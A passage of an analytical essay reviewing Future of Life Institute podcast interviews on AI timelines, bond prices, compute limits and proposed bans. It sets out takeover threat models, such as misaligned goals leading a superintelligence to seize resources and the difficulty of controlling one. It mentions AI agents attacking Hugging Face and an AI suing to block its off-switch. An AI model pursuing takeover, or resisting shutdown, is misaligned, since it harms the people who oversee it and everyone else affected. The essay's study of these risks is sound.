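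The calculation overstates the feedback, though. Some of the growth in effective compute comes from new chip factories, which take years to build, and better software does little to shorten that time. Experiments also need time on scarce chips. And the tasks that AI cannot do become more important as it takes over the rest. If it did 90% of research instantly and at no cost, the last 10% would still limit progress to ten times the old pace.

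Davidson was right that AI research would be automated ahead of the wider economy. It is much harder to tell whether his three years have begun, because there is no agreed way to measure the share of cognitive tasks AI can do.

### What bond prices imply

Davidson and Docker spent five minutes discussing whether markets predict a fast takeoff. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia discussed the same question for most of his interview, FLI's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), released on 1 September. His argument comes from an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, first published in January 2023.

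People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise. Economists usually write the relation as

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone who is getting richer. Take an impatience of 1% and a *θ* of 1. With expected growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. With expected growth of 30%, it is 31%. At that pace incomes double in under three years, and Halperin's own estimates suggest a *θ* above 1, which would push the rate higher still.

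Expected extinction also raises real interest rates, since people don't save for years they don't expect to see. A yearly extinction risk of 5% adds about five points to the rate. Halperin prefers interest rates to share prices as a measure of AI expectations mainly because either outcome would raise rates, whereas good AI might raise share prices and fatal AI would send them to zero. Yet real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when he and his co-authors wrote, so investors appeared not to expect transformative AI. If investors were wrong, Chow and colleagues estimated that they were missing $1 trillion in potential profit in the US Treasury market alone.

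The test is better at ruling out a high chance of extinction within ten years than a similar chance of transformative AI by the 2050s. A bond that pays in 30 years is worth nothing to a holder who has died, and very little to one who has become a hundred times richer. If investors put the chance of either outcome at *p*, the bond loses about that fraction of its price, and its yearly rate rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/30. A 50% chance of transformative AI by the 2050s would therefore add only 2.3 percentage points, which could be mistaken for ordinary movement in rates. Real rates rose by two to three points in the four years after the depths of the pandemic, and Halperin thought this was probably because central banks were fighting inflation. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add seven points to the ten-year rate, which would be very hard to miss.

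Docker raised an objection that Halperin credited to the economist Phil Trammell. If AI will bring new goods, such as drugs that extend life, people may save to buy them. A rich member of Genghis Khan's horde could buy little with more money except another horse, but he would have saved for a vaccine. Halperin considered this one of the two or three best arguments against his view. He replied that faster growth has coincided with higher interest rates across 60 countries, and that people in such a boom could probably afford the new goods without having saved.

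Fear of unemployment could also make people save more, especially if a few owners capture the gains. A trader who is sure bonds are mispriced may have to wait decades to profit, so the market's mistakes about the distant future can last. Halperin was less worried that secrecy would keep information out of prices. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian identified an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb from the share prices of metal producers, and his employer made him destroy the draft.

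Halperin told Docker that he was substantially more bullish about transformative AI than investors were, and that he now spent at least half his time on the economics of AI.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the race

Docker asked Halperin how he would settle an argument with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then expected AGI in 2027 or 2028. Halperin said markets made him less worried about timelines that short. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had been on the podcast two months earlier, on 3 July 2025, to discuss *AI 2027*, the scenario he wrote with his team at the AI Futures Project.

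In FLI's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said it would take about a year to get from an AI that can replace programmers to superintelligence, though it could go five times faster or several times slower. His team guessed how long human scientists would need for each step and divided by how much AI would speed them up. Going from an AI that equals the best AI researchers to one that is far better would take people 19 years. At 25 times the human pace, that is nine months, and in the team's scenario it takes only a couple of months because the speedup keeps growing. The last step, to superintelligence in every field, would take people another 95 years. Kokotajlo said these figures were intuitions and did not want anyone to put much weight on them.

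Docker asked whether a shortage of chips would be an obstacle. Kokotajlo answered that the estimates already assume no new chips, and that John von Neumann's brain shows how much intelligence a small machine can have. Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need, while Kokotajlo treated it as proof of how little would be enough. The brain shows that an efficient design exists, but not how fast anyone can find it, and the forecast depends on that speed.

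Because safety takes time, Kokotajlo expected company leaders in a race to repeatedly face a choice between a faster system and one whose reasoning people can still read, and to choose the faster one nearly every time. In a short takeoff, they would also stop selling their best models, because the computing power would be worth more to their own research. The economy would look much as it does today until an "army of superintelligences" arrived. His main recommendation was transparency. He guessed that only about 700 people in the world had real expertise in aligning such systems, and any one company employs a small fraction of them.

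An ordinary-looking economy is therefore no evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast. He named a better test, saying that his timelines would lengthen dramatically if progress on long programming tasks slowed. Halperin, citing METR, said that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months and had reached two and a quarter hours with GPT-5. At that pace, it would reach roughly eleven hours sixteen months later. Agents now often finish day-long programming jobs, which suggests that progress has at least kept to the trend.

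*AI 2027* relies on more than that, because it assumes that each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. Much of the forecast's drama comes from this assumption. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next takes about six, then about five, and an infinite number of doublings fits into less than four years.

### Neither a bubble nor a normal technology

Kokotajlo conceded that AI could master the programming benchmarks and still fall short of AGI. FLI's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026), released on 29 April, also covered the gap between test scores and useful work. Wildeford is a leading AI forecaster and head of policy at the AI Policy Network. According to FLI's show notes, he argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. A bubble would mean that investors had paid for profits that never come, while a normal technology would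 spread over decades, as electricity did, and leave people time to adapt.

The spending is on the scale of past booms. In September 2025 Halperin put capital expenditure by the largest technology companies at about 1% of GDP, comparable to the peak of the dot-com boom. British railway investment averaged about 2% of GDP for 25 years in the nineteenth century. Railways were useful and still ruined many investors, so Wildeford could be right about the technology even if some shareholders lose everything.

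Halperin had offered Docker several explanations for why AI had changed the economy so little despite its high benchmark scores. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool, as factories did with electricity. In a Microsoft experiment, workers given an AI assistant spent much less time on email but just as long in meetings. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks leave out most of what a job involves.

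Halperin pointed out that a benchmark needs answers that someone can grade. Mathematical Olympiad problems are much easier to grade than an economics paper, so high scores could make AI look more ready for ordinary work than it is. METR found that AI did worse on messy programming tasks than on tidy ones but improved just as fast on both, although METR had few very messy tasks to test. Jobs also involve many unexpected situations, and Cotra had expected in 2022 that the first transformative systems would know a great deal but be relatively slow with anything new.

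Halperin's own counterargument to a slow spread of AI was that firms would not have to reorganise for an AI that could take over a remote worker's job. To find out how close AI is to that, he wanted the US government to measure how well it does each of the 19,000 tasks in an official list of what American workers do, and to repeat the measurements as models improve. The results would also help show whether AI has reached Davidson's 20%.

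## The institute's positions on its own podcast, the guests who disagree, and its reach

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads FLI, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that could take over a worker's whole job, whereas Halperin wanted the US government to measure how close AI is to doing so. Aguirre has appeared on the podcast, which FLI pays for, three times since March 2025 to make his case.

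### What Aguirre would forbid

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) classifies AI systems by three properties. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, general if it can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for, and intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. By his classification, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor intelligent. People have all three properties, and Aguirre thinks a machine that also had them would replace people instead of helping them. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which does not combine all three.

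His rules get stricter as more of the properties are present. Most of the rules depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is below an agreed limit.

| AI system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
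| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A company could therefore build AGI if it could guarantee that the system was safe, which nobody can currently do. The last row is an outright ban, which only an international agreement could lift. No AI output could result from more than 10^27 calculations, and no system could run at more than 10^20 calculations a second. Aguirre estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10^18 calculations a second, so the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips. At full speed, they would reach the 10^27 limit in just under four months.

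The total includes every calculation that could have changed the output. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training counts too, which closes a loophole. For enforcement, Aguirre relies on the handful of companies that make AI chips. Each chip would carry a secret key, and any high-speed cluster as powerful as about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission to keep computing. An inspector could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away.

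Regulation on this scale takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. For systems with all three properties, he wants strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. He also wants joint and several liability, which holds everyone responsible for the product liable and leaves them to divide the damages among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted compute.

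Aguirre's best argument is that alignment would not be enough. Even if a company could build an AGI that obeyed it perfectly, rival governments would see a weapon they could not match, and he expects them to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. If the AGI did not obey, it would threaten everyone. He concludes that the race can only end well if the participants agree to stop. But this assumes that governments would see a lead in AI as decisive. If they expected to catch up within months, they would have much less reason to start a war.

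Aguirre's claim that nobody could control a superintelligence is weaker. He compares the attempt to a fern controlling General Motors, and cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs as many possible responses as there are disturbances to counteract. The law rules out directing everything a superintelligence does, but not controlling one thing, such as whether it is on. Aguirre himself hopes for mathematical proofs that a person can always shut a system down.

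The compute limits have quickly become outdated, as Aguirre warned they might. He cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen 2.5-fold every year. At that rate, a model that once needed ten times the limit would fit under it after two and a half years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would have been allowed under Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher.

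The speed limit would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. If each of the 1,200 agents had kept one H100 busy, their combined computing speed would have been about 1% of the limit. Aguirre's tiers might have applied, since agents that finish day-long jobs in many fields nearly have all three properties. But companies already sell such agents, and Aguirre wrote that it is exceedingly difficult to roll a system back once people are using it.

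### Docker interviews the head of FLI

Docker raised some of these problems. FLI's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) includes ten minutes on whether reasoning models undermine limits on compute. These models improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, so a limit on training alone would miss much of their ability. Aguirre's essay addresses this by also counting the computing used to answer questions. Docker spent another ten minutes on why alignment isn't enough and nine on disagreement about AI. He spent less than three minutes on how people would decide whether they want AGI, although Aguirre wants "humanity as a whole" to make that decision.

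In May 2026, Aguirre returned to discuss his essay series *A Better Path for AI*. FLI's chapter headings for the interview, such as "Escaping replacement dynamics" and "Pro-human tool AI", sound more like his vocabulary than like objections. This is only weak evidence that Docker went easier on him, since the headings may not reflect how hard the questions were.

Neither interview has a chapter on the downsides of delaying AGI. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until AGI was safe. About 60 million people die every year, and those who died during the wait would not benefit. His July 2025 interview on Clearer Thinking came closer to this problem, with a question about whether anything that matters needs general intelligence.

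Another member of FLI's staff, Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, has given the fullest answer to that question on the podcast. She argued in early 2026 that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. FLI released an interview with her and a reading of her essay that lasts more than two hours.

Aguirre's most recent appearance was in FLI's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, released on 2 December 2026. The title fits his 2025 essay, in which he demands an off-switch that nobody can remove. An AI with a legal right to stay on could go to court to stop its owner from using the switch. But some rights would still let the owner use it. Laws against cruelty to animals, for example, protect animals without giving them control. Docker had also discussed AI rights with the philosopher William MacAskill,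 in a chapter on moral errors. If AI systems can suffer, refusing them any protection could be such an error on a very large scale.

### The case for a ban

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants much stricter limits than Aguirre. In September 2025 he discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the FLI episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*. He means the book's title literally. He told Yascha Mounk on another podcast that if anyone builds AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everybody on Earth dies.

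Like Leahy, Soares starts from the fact that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while a system is weak. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI systems to end up with goals just as far from what their makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and when nobody can interfere. A system strong enough to take over would therefore have a reason to do so, even if it had nothing against people.

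Engineers usually learn from failures, but Soares thinks the first failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. Most of his case depends on this. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, weaker systems will fail first, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and people can study what went wrong. Soares could reply that a fix that works on a system too weak to take over may not work on a stronger one that could. That is a good reason to think the risk is high, but a much weaker reason to think extinction is nearly certain, even if, as he told Clearer Thinking, he means only AI built with anything like today's methods and understanding.

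Soares and Yudkowsky suggest a treaty barring anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Aguirre would start close monitoring at about 1,000 chips. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Soares discussed whether the United States and China could agree to a worldwide freeze. Aguirre finds some hope in the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals after accepting that neither could win a nuclear war. But both governments knew from Hiroshima what the bomb could do, and no one has yet seen what a superintelligence would do.

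Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, spent much of his interview of 20 February 2026 on how to get a ban. According to FLI, he wants to ban systems that can outsmart and overpower people. He and Docker compared AI with tobacco, an awkward precedent because governments restricted tobacco only after decades of deaths, and a ban on superintelligence would have to come before any deaths occurred. In 2024 Miotti had presented Docker with an earlier plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all the most advanced AI development under a single international body. Aguirre also endorsed that plan, but thought it would take even more political will than his own. The 2026 episode also served as campaign material, since FLI's notes link to ControlAI's tools for contacting lawmakers and to its job openings.

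### Guests who would keep building

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, is more hopeful because people have made many dangerous technologies safer. FLI's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, released on 21 July 2023, has a twelve-minute chapter on safety as part of progress, an idea he had explained in his essay *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022). He sees safety as something inventors improve, like speed or price. For example, better brakes, seat belts and airbags made cars safer without people having to give up driving.

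Docker and Crawford then discussed whether to slow down specific technologies and how AI differs from others. Asking how AI differs is the right challenge, because seat belts came only after many crashes. Crawford had partly answered it in *Four Lenses on AI Risks* (2023). AI can fail like buggy software or like a complex system such as a power grid, and engineers have long experience of both. But it can also act like an agent whose interests differ from its owner's, or like an advanced culture meeting a weaker one, and history is much less reassuring about those cases. His disagreement with Soares is therefore about whether people will survive the accidents they need to learn from.

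Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI. In FLI's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), released on 23 May, he doubted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could reach human level, because he thought they fundamentally lack creativity. The theorems AI has proved since then are hard to reconcile with his view of its creativity. He still expected these models could take over about 95% of jobs, since most jobs don't require invention. That forecast is close to what Aguirre fears.

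Docker and Goertzel spent fourteen minutes on whether alignment is achievable. Goertzel pointed out in the opening of FLI's transcript that human values contradict each other and keep changing. He thought an AGI's values could be more coherent, and wanted them to develop through give and take with people. But a coherent system wouldn't necessarily be kind, since it could consistently pursue a single goal that leaves no room for people.

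Goertzel also wants AGI development to be open and decentralised, as Liron Shapira explained when introducing him on another podcast, *Doom Debates*. Goertzel strongly disagrees with Soares's book, although the institute that Soares now leads once sponsored some of Goertzel's work. Aguirre shares Goertzel's fear of concentrated power but rejects his remedy, because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safety measures. He also doubts that openness would spread power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. But Aguirre's own plan would also concentrate a great deal of power, because it would let an official switch off any large data centre. He admits that it looks a lot like nationalising computation.

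### Companions, children and "pro-human" AI

In 2026 the podcast gave more time to harm that chatbots may already be doing. Docker had previously covered this as one topic among several, including in a twelve-minute discussion of chatbots and mental health with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Now he devoted whole interviews to it, with Zak Stein, who studies child development and education, early in the year; Michael Toscano and Claire Boine soon after Aguirre's May interview; and Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, in October.

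Much of this concerns attachment, the bond that makes a child feel safe with a parent and influences later relationships. Stein discussed how AI that seems human can exploit this bond, and what AI toys and companions might do to children. Boine, who according to FLI teaches technology law and AI governance at the European University Institute, discussed how companion apps make money. Many are free at first and charge for extra features, which gives companies a reason to make users dependent on the apps. Toscano, whose subjects included sexualised chatbots and self-harm, wants governments to hold technology accountable to families.

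FLI's campaigns use similar language. Its website lists "Protect What's Human" and the "Pro-Human AI Declaration" among its recent projects, both under communications. In May, Aguirre discussed races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, connecting a lonely teenager's use of a chatbot with an AI that runs the economy. The next two guests, Toscano and Boine, both talked about AI companions. The sequence looks planned, although Docker may just have invited people who work on a problem that was in the news.

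The subject could bring FLI new allies, because parents can worry about a chatbot without believing that AI will cause extinction. It does much less to support a ban on superintelligence, because age limits and rules on sexual content would address many of the harms these guests discussed without restricting the largest training runs.

### FLI's guests and Docker's own views

FLI's leaders were on the podcast unusually often in autumn 2026. At least seven interviews came out between 29 September and 2 December, including one each with Meia Chita-Tegmark, Max Tegmark (*What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*) and Aguirre. All three came out in the last five weeks of that period, along with one with Leahy, a long-standing ally, which left little room for guests who think the danger is small. Of the last 16 interviews Docker conducted up to and including Aguirre's in May, only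 two were with FLI staff, Aguirre and Javorsky. (Another guest, Oly Sourbut, works for the related Future of Life Foundation.)

Docker seems more optimistic than his guests overall. In his 2024 interview with the Foresight Institute, he looked forward to technologies that would let people explore new kinds of experience and consciousness. He also expected mental health to improve greatly, with people easily managing their own well-being and becoming happier and more productive. He does not always take FLI's side in interviews. He told Leahy that the argument for racing China was a live one, whereas Aguirre rejects that argument in his essay.

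### Audience and influence

FLI announces episodes in its newsletter, which has more than 70,000 subscribers, but it is unclear how many of them listen. Between late March 2025 and mid-May 2026, FLI's page on the podcast app Castbox went from 975 to 1,017 subscribers, a rise of 4%, and from 38,407 to 41,900 plays, a rise of 9%. The feed gained 39 episodes in that time, a rise of 17%, so even if every new play was of a new episode, those episodes got an average of only about 90 plays each. Castbox is one app among many, so its figures don't measure the whole audience, but they suggest slow growth.

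FLI quotes praise from listeners on its website, but one reviewer thanks "Lucas and team", so that review is about Perry's interviews. A few of Docker's interviews have reached other audiences. *The Cognitive Revolution* rebroadcast one with Leahy, and Crawford posted a link to his on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

None of this shows that the podcast has affected policy or research. Any effect would be hard to isolate, because its guests make the same arguments elsewhere. Soares also presented his to Mounk, Carnegie and Clearer Thinking, and Miotti's group presses its case directly with lawmakers, so a politician who came to favour a ban could have heard the arguments from any of these sources.
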